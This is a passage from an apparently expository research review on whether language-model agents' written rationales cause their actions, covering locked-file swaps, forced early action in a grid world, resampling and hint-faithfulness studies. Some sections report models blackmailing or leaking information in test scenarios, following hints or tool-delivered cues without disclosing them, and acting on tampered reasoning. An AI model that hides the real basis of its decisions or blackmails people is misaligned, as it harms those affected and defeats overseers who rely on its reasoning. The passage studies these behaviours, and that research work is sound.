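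This is strong evidence that the text itself can determine the action, because the model wrote the text under a different history and only the words carried over. Without any rationale, Qwen3-8B moved the file in only 4 of 114 cases in the locked versions, so most of the forbidden moves in the swap came from the misleading text.

The researchers repeated the swap on files that the job had switched once, so the agent had to reverse the lock given in the first message. The table counts moves of the file according to its current lock.

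| Rationale | Qwen3-8B, locked | Qwen3-8B, unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, locked | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Written for this version | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| *Number of pairs* | *122* | *122* | *303* | *303* |

Without a rationale, both models tended to act on the outdated lock. Qwen3-8B's own rationale corrected this, and a swapped rationale reversed the correction. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own rationale had greatly reduced forbidden moves without increasing permitted ones.

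Mouseli and Moayedi describe this as a difference between the models, but Qwen3.5-9B may still have followed its rationale. Rationales written for the unlocked version led to 12 moves in each history, and those written for the locked version led to 7 in each. These totals would be expected if the action followed the text and the text rarely recommended a move. On 303 comparison pairs without a switch, the same model moved the locked file 155 times when it had the other version's rationale.

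The model's answers about the locks also suggest that the rationale is the weak part. The researchers asked whether a file was locked and measured how often a locked file received a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, where guessing gives 50%. After an odd number of switches, Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% both with and without its rationale, while Qwen3-8B rose from 28% without its rationale to 77% with it. When a model has not worked out the lock's state in its rationale, swapping that rationale can transfer little.

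In a finer test, the researchers returned to the files that had never been switched and edited only the explicit statements of the lock in the agent's rationale, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. Across both models and both versions, this changed whether the agent moved the file in only one case. One of Qwen3.5-9B's edited rationales read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

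In the locked version, the edits made Qwen3-8B's forbidden move about 67 times as likely on average, but the move had started out so unlikely that the agent still chose something else. The editing program missed statements such as "it's unlocked", and each edited rationale still contained a plan based on the original lock. The result suggests that a finished plan outweighs the facts stated before it, but those facts may still have mattered when the model was forming the plan.

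### Retention in other agents

The locked-file study tests two models from one developer, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, in a world of four files. The agents also have little need for retained notes, because every event stays in the context. An agent that loses or summarises its old observations may have only its notes as a record, so retaining those notes could matter much more.

Results from other models vary widely. In a November 2026 preprint, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues tested eight models on conversations that require several rounds of tool calls. They deleted all reasoning from before the user's latest message and kept the rest. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 34.4% of tasks with its old reasoning and 34.9% without it. Baichuan-M2-32B, a model four times the size, fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B's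 success rate also barely changed.

A fall to nearly zero seems too large to come only from lost information, because the commands and results were still in the history. The altered history may have disrupted the model's format or stopped it from reasoning, as the plain-text history did to Qwen3-8B. Measuring how much Baichuan reasoned after the deletion would help test this. Success rates also don't measure how much work a model did. Qwen3-8B completed one task both with and without its old reasoning, but it made 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it.

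Results differ even for the same model and family of tasks. In the peer-reviewed study *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that retention improved the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 points. They also found that changing only how the program lays out the conversation moved scores by 6 to 8 points, so layout could explain the conflicting results for Qwen3-8B.

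Models trained to use their old reasoning may depend on it more. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models designed to keep their old reasoning, keeping it improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in long searches and software work. But *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), a preprint, found that keeping old reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result in three of four kinds of conversation.

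### Reusing an earlier rationale

The locked-file results suggest that an agent could sometimes skip a new rationale and rely on an old one, provided that nothing important has changed. Cheng and colleagues built their training method on this idea. They take a successful run, delete one rationale and measure how much less likely the recorded actions become. Let $\ell_j$ be the average log-probability per token of the action at step $j$ before the deletion, and $\tilde\ell_j$ the same average after it. They discard the rationale at step $t$ only if

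$$\ell_j - \tilde\ell_j \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j \ge t$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. The rule covers later actions as well as the current one, so it keeps a rationale that serves only as a note for a later step. The method always keeps the first rationale and carries each accepted deletion forward when it tests the next.

After training on these runs and then with reinforcement learning, their agent wrote no rationale on 70% of turns in ScienceWorld, 56% in WebShop and 52% in AppWorld. In a task that required searching for answers to factual questions, it skipped the rationale on only 6% of turns, possibly because each search result brings information that no earlier rationale could have taken into account. In ScienceWorld, the rationales it did write were also longer, averaging 273 tokens compared with 132 before reinforcement learning.

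The rule does not distinguish actions that depend on an older rationale from those that need none. This is reasonable for saving tokens, but it leaves the role of memory unclear. Deleting the older rationales too would separate the two cases. In the locked-file task, that kind of deletion raised violations among agents without a new rationale, so the older rationales had been helping to prevent them.

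The rule also uses only the events in the recorded run. An old rationale may support the next five actions in that run but be wrong if a lock changes after the second action. Adding such a change to a run, as in the test of stale notes, would show whether the trained agent starts writing rationales again when its earlier reasoning no longer applies.

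## When the action is settled and whether it follows the text

The swaps in the locked-file task showed that a complete rationale can determine an action. But a rationale can be more than a hundred sentences long, and the action may be settled early in the text. To find out when, researchers cut the rationale off at several points and make the model act immediately.

### Forced early action

The experimenter takes a finished rationale, cuts it after the first sentence, closes the reasoning block and adds the opening words of the action. The model's probabilities for the next token then show which action it would take if it had to stop there. The experimenter repeats this after two sentences, three sentences and so on. Here is an invented example for the file-tidying agent, in which each row adds one sentence to the rationale:

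| Sentence added | Check the lock | Move the file | Skip the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The report looks finished. | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| But the list marks it as locked. | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| The request says to leave locked files alone. | 3% | 2% | 95% |

The preferred action changes from checking to moving to skipping, and then stays the same. Let $\hat a_k$ be the most probable action after $k$ sentences. The commitment point is the earliest place after which this action no longer changes:

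$$k^* = \min\{k : \hat a_j = \hat a_k \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$$

In the example, $k^* = 2$. The third sentence makes the model more confident but does not change its choice. An experimenter can find the commitment point only after seeing the whole rationale, because any later sentence could change the choice again.

Truncation tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called them "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 rationales per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The rationales averaged only four sentences. The complete rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

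For each set, Lanham and colleagues also calculated roughly how often a truncated rationale led to a different answer from the complete one, averaged over all the cuts. This measure was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions. It had little connection with how much rationales improved accuracy. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had the second-highest value (0.26), but rationales raised accuracy there by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a text, rationales lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet truncating them changed answers about as often as on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where rationales helped.

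### A moving preference in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues applied forced early action to an agent in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, an October 2026 preprint. The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and moves around a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes a rationale and chooses one of four directions. It doesn't see its earlier steps, so retention cannot affect the results.

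The researchers cut the rationales for 1,276 decisions at up to 80 places each. The average probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the rationale to 0.92 in the last quarter. The median commitment point came at 49% of the rationale, after an average of 6.0 changes of preference. More than 500 tokens typically followed the commitment point.

If six changes fell at random places in a rationale, the last would come on average six-sevenths (86%) of the way through. The real changes came mostly near the beginning, and the chance that the preferred action differed at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last. But an average of six is weak evidence about a typical decision, because a few long rationales in which the preferred action kept switching could account for many of the changes.

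The commitment point also depends on how "settled" is defined. It is based only on which action is most probable, so an action with a probability of 0.4 can count as settled. If "settled" means that the eventual action stays above 0.8, the median commitment point moves from 49% to 65% of the way through the rationale. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the preferred action changed at some later point 8.9% of the time.

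The agent sometimes favored a move before the rationale began. With no rationale, it gave the move it eventually chose an average probability of 0.66 when that move was right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. Decisions to go right also settled earliest, 39% of the way through the rationale, compared with 61% for going down. Part of the early commitment may therefore reflect a tendency to go right that happened to suit the grid.

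The model might also have been repeating a move it had just written. Okcu and colleagues checked this by using only cuts before the rationale first mentioned a possible move. The probability of the eventual action rose almost exactly as before, from 0.35 to 0.92. This is reassuring, although decisions with no move mentioned until late in the rationale are an unusual group, and only 37% of decisions settled before the first mention. In 753 decisions, the rationale clearly stated the final choice. The forced action had settled before that statement in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens.

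The reason the preference kept changing is less clear. For 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model after each sentence about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes in preferred action coincided with one of these six answers becoming correct or incorrect. The changes were also not reliably improvements, since 182 went from a poor move to an optimal one and 161 went the other way. Evidently the model was not just correcting mistakes about its surroundings, and some of the changes may reflect changes in its planned route, which the six questions did not cover.

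### Easy questions and different models

Other researchers have used forced answers on single questions and found that the point at which the answer is settled varies a great deal. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, compared forced answers with the verdicts of a monitor, a second language model that read the rationale so far and named the coming answer if it could. On MMLU, where most questions only require the model to recall a fact, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the beginning, but the monitor could not name that answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers and the monitor both started near chance and improved gradually.

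Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two methods improved, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.334 and 0.185 respectively. They conclude that models genuinely reason through hard questions but often only appear to reason through easy ones.

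In a June 2026 preprint, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found that the point at which a model settled on its answer depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. They located the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence. On four sets of maths, logic and science problems, this sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the rationale for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. However, they excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a rationale. Those are probably the questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers, so the two findings may be compatible.

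The grid-world results give some support to difficulty as an explanation. The median commitment point was at 32% for the shortest quarter of rationales and 60% for the longest quarter. If the agent writes more when a decision is harder, it also settles later on harder decisions.

The studies also differ on whether the model settles suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues found that the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process in the same model. Their smooth average curve is weak evidence for this, because sudden jumps at different places would also average out to a smooth curve. The model's repeated changes of preference are better evidence. The tasks may explain the difference, since a maths problem may have one step that reveals the answer, while an agent on a grid can keep comparing several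 reasonable routes.

### Changing the text in the grid world

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the forced action follows the rationale when the rationale conflicts with the prompt. For 396 pairs of decisions that had ended in different moves, they took the prompt from one decision and added part of the rationale from the other, cut at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. At all three cuts, the model gave the move that belonged to the swapped rationale an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt.

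The prompt still had some influence. With the longest rationales, the model's preferred move matched the rationale in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and rationale belonged together. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched rationale changed the forced action in only 5.8% of cases.

The result at the 10% cut is puzzling. With only the first 10% of the agent's own rationale written, the action it eventually took had an average probability of just 0.35. Yet the first 10% of a rationale swapped in from another decision gave that decision's move a probability of about 0.6. This may be because many of the swapped rationales came from decisions to go right, which the model tended to favour anyway. Results for each direction would test this. Much of the early text also describes the grid, so a swapped rationale may have misled the model about its position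 as well as suggesting a move.

In a smaller intervention, the researchers inserted one sentence at each of 240 cuts, in which the model appears to double-check the grid and concludes that its second choice is correct. They then forced an action immediately. The table leaves out 39 cuts where the second choice was the move the agent eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual action before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
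|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

The top group has only 40 cuts, so its 95% interval is wide, about 47% to 78%. A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cuts, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered, not just the interruption.

But the sentence names an action as correct, and the model has to act immediately afterwards. The test shows that the model usually follows a clear conclusion at the end of its rationale, but not how much the reasoning before that conclusion matters. The same problem arose with the phone agents whose prompts asked them to end each thought with the next action.

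### Why early commitment and strong influence are compatible

The action settles halfway through the rationale, but inserting one new sentence can usually overturn it. Both results can hold because the commitment point describes how the model's preference moved along the text it actually wrote, while the insertion shows what the model would do after different text.

In the tidying example, the preference for skipping the file settles after the second sentence, and the third does not change it. If the third sentence had been "The owner has just unlocked it", the model might have moved the file. The action still depends on the text at that point, but the actual third sentence also supports skipping the file.

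Even when the model commits early, the beginning of the rationale may have caused the choice, as the second sentence did in the example. Only a commitment point of zero means that the model would have preferred the same action without a rationale. In the grid world, the eventual action had an average probability of only 0.34 without a rationale, so the first half of the text could usually still affect the choice.

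Scalena and colleagues ran a more direct test on maths problems. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's rationales, either before or after the point where the answer had formed, and then forced the model to answer. Only 27% of the answers stayed the same when they altered half the numbers before that point, compared with 72% when they altered half the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first condition also removed all the later text, which might otherwise have outweighed the errors.

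The researchers call the later text "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no effect on the answer. That fits the model's original text, since removing it made little difference. But altering the text after that point still changed 28% of the answers, so it could still affect them. In an agent that retains its rationales, the later text might also serve as notes for the next step, and forcing the agent to act at the current step would not detect this.

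Forcing an action is also an intervention. Scalena and colleagues point out that the words added to force an action push the model to choose when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. The commitment point is therefore the point after which stopping the agent would not change its action, not necessarily when the model decided. This limits what researchers can infer from early commitment about whether a rationale explains an action.

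### How training changes the balance

A model's reliance on its rationale can change during training. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, actions with and without a rationale improved together, and the gap between them also stayed flat on household tasks that the model had not trained on. To rule out luck later in a task attempt, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions at the same decision point. It chose the action with a rationale at about the same rate throughout training. Its choices matched human judgment on 93 of the 100 examples that the researchers checked by hand.

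Rationales may have become more useful during training even though the gap stayed flat. Suppose success rises from 40% to 80% without a rationale and from 50% to 90% with one. The gap is 10 points both times, but the rationale prevents one failure in six early in training (failures fall from 60% to 50%) and one in two late in training (from 20% to 10%). Liu and colleagues show only that the advantage in points did not grow.

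The researchers also gave the model randomly chosen rationales, cut to various lengths, that supported a different action. In all three environments, later checkpoints (copies of the model saved further into training) more often kept the action they would have taken without any rationale. Short excerpts were especially unlikely to change the action.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt. They suggest that long prompts encourage this reliance because training on the action then mostly strengthens the link from the prompt to the action. In their agents, nearly 80% of the model's attention went to the prompt while it wrote the action. Attention is not a reliable measure of influence, but they also found that on tasks with shorter prompts, agreement between the actions with and without a rationale did not increase much during training.

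A more favourable interpretation is that a better-trained agent may be quicker to recognise that a random rationale does not fit its situation, and sensibly ignore it. Testing with errors that the model itself sometimes makes would help separate the two explanations. If later checkpoints also ignored correct rationales that improved on their first choice, that would be stronger evidence that their own reasoning had lost influence.

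### Cutting segments out of a rationale

Truncation removes everything after a certain point, so it cannot show which parts of the earlier text mattered. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, a May 2026 preprint, Chen, Li and colleagues instead cut selected paragraphs from the rationales. The models they tested played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board and wrote rationales in which they considered possible moves, the opponent's replies and sometimes their own next moves.

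Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of the rationale by its purpose and the move it discussed. For each of three models, the researchers removed paragraphs, put the edited rationale back in the model's reasoning block, and had the model choose a move without further reasoning. Removing only the final decision changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns. The table shows the percentage of moves that changed for each model in the other conditions, where the researchers removed the listed text as well as the final decision.

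| Text removed | From the discussion of the chosen move | From the longest discussion of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| All but the paragraphs on the move itself | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| All but the paragraphs on the move or the opponent's reply | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The first row is good evidence that the discussion of the chosen move affects the choice. Removing a rejected move's discussion is a useful control, because it also shortens and disrupts the rationale. Even so, two of the three models kept their original move in more than 60% of turns when the whole discussion of it was removed. They could often find the same move from the board and the remaining text.

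Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models write about distant moves but don't act on them. They also found that a statistical model that used only the position after each candidate move predicted the language models' choices better than one that also used the deeper analysis. When only one of the two statistical models was right, it was the simpler one 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

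The removal experiment is weaker evidence about deep analysis. Suppose a model works out in one paragraph that a move will win in three turns, then writes in the next, "So this move looks very strong." The second paragraph discusses only the move itself, so the experiment leaves it in the rationale. The model can then choose the move without the deeper analysis, even though that analysis produced the verdict. The locked-file experiment had a similar problem, because the edits to the lock statements left the finished plan in place.

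To test the deeper analysis properly, an experimenter would have to delete it and let the model rewrite everything after it. If the verdict and the move stayed the same, the deleted text probably contributed little.

### Unnatural edits and resampling

All these interventions are open to the objection that the model probably would not have written the edited text itself. It may treat a strange sentence as a mistake and ignore it, or follow it in a way it would never follow its own reasoning. The locked-file swaps were milder than most, because the same model wrote each rationale from a history that differed in one fact. A rationale taken from another position on a grid, or edited by hand, is further from what the model would normally write.

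*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025, preprint) proposes resampling as a remedy. The experimenter keeps the rationale before a chosen sentence and has the model write many new versions of that sentence. To test the effect of doubt, for example, the experimenter selects the versions that express doubt and lets the model continue from each one. Because the model wrote these sentences in that context, they are at least plausible for that model.

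The researchers compared this with less natural insertions in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or reveal private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, such as ones about ethics or other options. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in another context mostly had almost no effect on the final outcome. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour entirely.

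The immediate effects on the text differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of the resampled sentences had no visible effect on the next part of the rationale, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of the others. But the share that changed the model's plan was similar (67.4% against 62.0% to 64.7%). A resampled sentence may also contain more than the experimenter wanted. For example, a sentence that expresses doubt about blackmail may go on to suggest a different plan, and the suggestion, rather than the doubt, may change the outcome.

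On this evidence, unnatural edits tend to understate a rationale's influence, yet a handwritten sentence in the grid world had a very large effect, probably because the agent had to act immediately after the insertion. The models in the blackmail scenario kept reasoning and could ignore or correct the inserted sentence. The grid-world figures may therefore overstate how often one stray sentence would change an agent's final action. Letting the grid-world agent finish its rationale after the insertion would test this.

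Macar and colleagues also used resampling to make a swap more natural. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 rationales that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first part of each rationale to the same question without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they moved more of the rationale, which shows that the text carried the hint's effect without mentioning it.

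Resampling also deals with ideas that come back. If an experimenter deletes a sentence, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, which makes the sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the rationale. Let $P_{\text{kept}}$ be the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, and $P_{\text{absent}}$ the distribution when its idea never returns. They measured the effect by

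$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{absent}} \,\|\, P_{\text{kept}}) = \sum_o P_{\text{absent}}(o)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{absent}}(o)}{P_{\text{kept}}(o)}$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, from explicit blackmail to accepting the situation. The value is zero if the two distributions are the same.

In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The models chose blackmail about as often without the statements about survival, even though a reader might have taken those statements as the motive.

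Resampling cannot measure the effect of an idea that the model almost never writes in a given context, because the experimenter cannot collect enough examples. It also requires far more samples than forcing actions. The grid-world rationales averaged about 120 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 12,000 continuations for one decision, compared with at most 80 forced actions. An experimenter could reduce this number by using forced actions to find the commitment point, then resampling only the few sentences on either side of it.

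## What a with-and-without comparison can and cannot prove

An experimenter who runs an agent with and without its rationale measures the total effect of the rationale step. For an action $a$ in a context $x$, this is the difference between the two probabilities that describe the agent's choice:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{with}}(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x)$$

The total effect includes everything that comes with the step: the words, the extra tokens and any change of format. It is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to pay for rationales. Someone who reads rationales as explanations needs the effect of what they say, which is harder to measure. The condition without a rationale contains no text that could have said something different, so the experimenter has to supply a reference text, $r_0$. The total effect then splits into two parts:

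$$P_{\text{with}}(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x) = \left[P_{\text{with}}(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x, r_0)\right] + \left[\pi(a \mid x, r_0) - \pi(a \mid x)\right]$$

The first bracket is the content effect relative to $r_0$. The second is the effect of having $r_0$ there instead of nothing.

The size of the content effect depends on the reference text that the agent's own rationale is compared with. In the locked-file task, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without a rationale and 6% with its own, a total effect of 43 points. The content effect is 41 points when the reference is filler (47%). It is 76 points when the reference is a rationale from another history (82%), which exceeds the total effect because the borrowed text misled the agent. These splits are rough because the texts also changed how many attempts the agent made. Anyone who reports a content effect should name the reference.

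### Crossing histories with rationales

A good reference is a rationale that the same agent wrote in almost the same situation, as in the locked-file swaps. Let $x$ be a history in which a file is locked, $x'$ the same history with the file unlocked, and $r$ and $r'$ the rationales that the agent wrote for them. Let $p(x, r)$ be the chance that the agent moves the file, given that history and that rationale. Then

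$$\text{history effect} = p(x', r) - p(x, r), \qquad \text{rationale effect} = p(x, r') - p(x, r)$$

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) call the same two quantities the "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect", terms from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The two effects may not add up to the whole change, $p(x', r') - p(x, r)$. The remainder is an interaction, which appears, for example, if an agent follows a rationale only when the history agrees with it.

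Two hypothetical agents show why this design is worth the extra work. Without a rationale, each agent moves a locked file 20% of the time and an unlocked file 80% of the time, so each is right 80% of the time. With its own rationale, each is right 90% of the time.

| History | Rationale written for | Agent A moves the file | Agent B moves the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 10% | 10% |
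| Locked | Unlocked | 90% | 10% |
| Unlocked | Locked | 10% | 90% |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 90% | 90% |

Agents A and B both gain ten points from the rationale step, so a with-and-without comparison can't distinguish them. Agent A has a rationale effect of 80 points and a history effect of zero, while Agent B has a rationale effect of zero and a history effect of 80 points. Agent B might gain its ten points because it was trained to give commands only after a block of reasoning, and so makes more mistakes when it has to act immediately.

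The difference matters to anyone who reads or edits the text. Correcting a mistake in the rationale changes agent A's action but not agent B's. Qwen3-8B behaved much like agent A in the locked-file swaps, while the grid-world agent fell between agents A and B because the prompt still had some influence on its moves.

### "The action changed, so the stated reasons explain it"

Researchers often rely on rationales as explanations. For the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the rationale reflecting the model's internal computation.

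A change in the action supports that reading only under three conditions. First, the two versions of the agent must differ only in the rationale, so removing it must not also alter the format or the room left for the action. Second, the rationale's content must cause the change, which it does not for agent B. Third, that content must include the considerations that decided the action.

Even agent A can fail the last condition. Suppose the user remarks that the manager hates a cluttered folder, and the agent then writes that a half-written report "looks finished" and archives it. The rationale caused the agent to archive the report, and a swap would confirm this. But the user's remark may have caused the rationale, which doesn't mention the remark.

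Barez and colleagues list four properties of a faithful rationale. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning instead of being reached first and justified afterwards. The rationale must also be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and it should be sound, reasoning correctly. They are less strict about soundness because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. Removing or swapping a rationale tests relevance and dependence but not completeness, because the experimenter changes only the text, not the considerations it might have omitted.

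Hint experiments do change the considerations. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the rationale mentions the hint.

The best-known early example is a 2023 study by Turpin and others, which Barez and colleagues summarise. The researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The rationales contained detailed arguments for whichever answer the model had picked, but no mention of the order of the options.

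In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen's team inserted an explicit answer into the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose this answer, although they would often have picked another without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

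A rationale can also help produce an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

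### Does an omitted hint make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short description of it has to leave something out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose rationales omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then asked whether the rationales that omitted the hint affected the answer.

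They tested this with the crossed design, using histories that differed in the hint. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the researchers gave a model the question without the hint but with the rationale it had written under the hint, the hinted answer became more probable for every model and every set of questions. The hint was affecting the answer through the rationale, even though the rationale didn't mention it. Macar and colleagues also found this when they moved parts of such rationales to questions without a hint. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's metadata, its direct effect was generally larger, so the rationale mattered less.

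This is good evidence that a rationale can influence an answer without mentioning everything else that did. It does little to help a reader identify the unmentioned influences, and the tidying agent's rationale, "looks finished," would pass the same test.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many rationales for each question and measured how often at least one of $k$ mentioned the hint. For one model, this reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. They read the rise as a sign that the model could report the hint but often lacked the space. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its rationales would mention it at least once in 16 with a probability of

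$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} = 89\%$$

The rise alone therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that two other kinds of hint showed almost no rise in the small models, which suggests that models report some influences more readily than others. But someone overseeing an agent usually sees only one rationale, so the relevant rate is the one for a single sample.

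Their automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Because recall was low, some rationales they counted as not mentioning the hint did mention it. They repeated two other tests on rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

The results also depend heavily on whether the researcher checks the thinking text or the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a preprint, examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The thinking text referred to the hint in 87.9% of them and the visible answer in 32.9%. *Lie to Me* (2026), another preprint, reports 93.0% for the thinking text of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.0% for its visible answers. It also reports 95.5% for the thinking text of DeepSeek-R1, far above the 39% in the 2025 study. The studies may differ in their hints,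 model settings and definitions of an acknowledgment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counts keywords that refer to the hint, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Where a company hides the thinking text, the lower figures for visible answers are more relevant.

### Considerations that reach an agent through its tools

Many influences on an agent come from text its user never typed, such as emails, stored notes and search results. In an August 2026 preprint, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether models report these influences as readily as those in the user's message. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the context reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. This cue is either a plain summary of the user's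 views or raw material such as Slack messages. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote into the transcript.

The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on 5,000 such prompts. They looked at answers that took the side the cue favoured, and measured how often the rationale stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Let $F$ be the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ the share of those whose rationale states the decision. The share that follow it silently is

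$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half the answers follow the cue, a fall in $V$ from 70% to 30% raises $U$ from 15% to 35% without any change in the answers.

In all 15 models, $V$ was lower when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. $V$ was also lower for raw material than for summaries.

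These results are worrying for agents, but $U$ probably overstates how much tailoring the models failed to report. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of the answers took the cued side. A model that picked sides at random would match the cue about half the time, with no tailoring to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue. They also say that their measure is not a causal test. The models answered after a ready-made tool call, so nobody yet knows whether the same gap appears when an agent chooses its own calls over a long task.

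Planted cues cover only the influences a researcher thought of. The preprint *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs counterfactual experiments on a wider range of behaviour and also finds rationales that leave out important parts of a decision. In some cases, the rationale contains no false cause, but a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it.

Even the simplest check, whether an agent's action matches the decision stated in its rationale, depends on how that decision is identified. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a preprint on simulated social agents, reports mismatch rates that differed by a factor of about ten between two methods. The high figure came from a program that took the last matching phrase as the decision, and the low figure came from a tag in which the agent declared its choice. The preprint concludes that the agents carried out their stated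 decisions but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. In such an agent, the decision at the end of the rationale explains the action well, but may not itself be explained by the reasoning that precedes it.

### "Nothing changed, so the rationale is decoration"

If an agent succeeds equally often with and without its rationale, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, or gains and losses may have cancelled out, as they partly did for the agents with a faulty search tool.

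A with-and-without comparison can miss a rationale's effect even when the agent takes the same action both ways at every decision, because the agent can have two routes to that action. Someone who adds up a bill on paper might have reached the same total in their head, but the total still came from the paper. An agent C that is right 90% of the time both with and without a rationale, and that follows swapped rationales exactly as agent A does, would have a total effect of zero and a rationale effect of 80 points. If someone tampered with its reasoning, it would move locked files.

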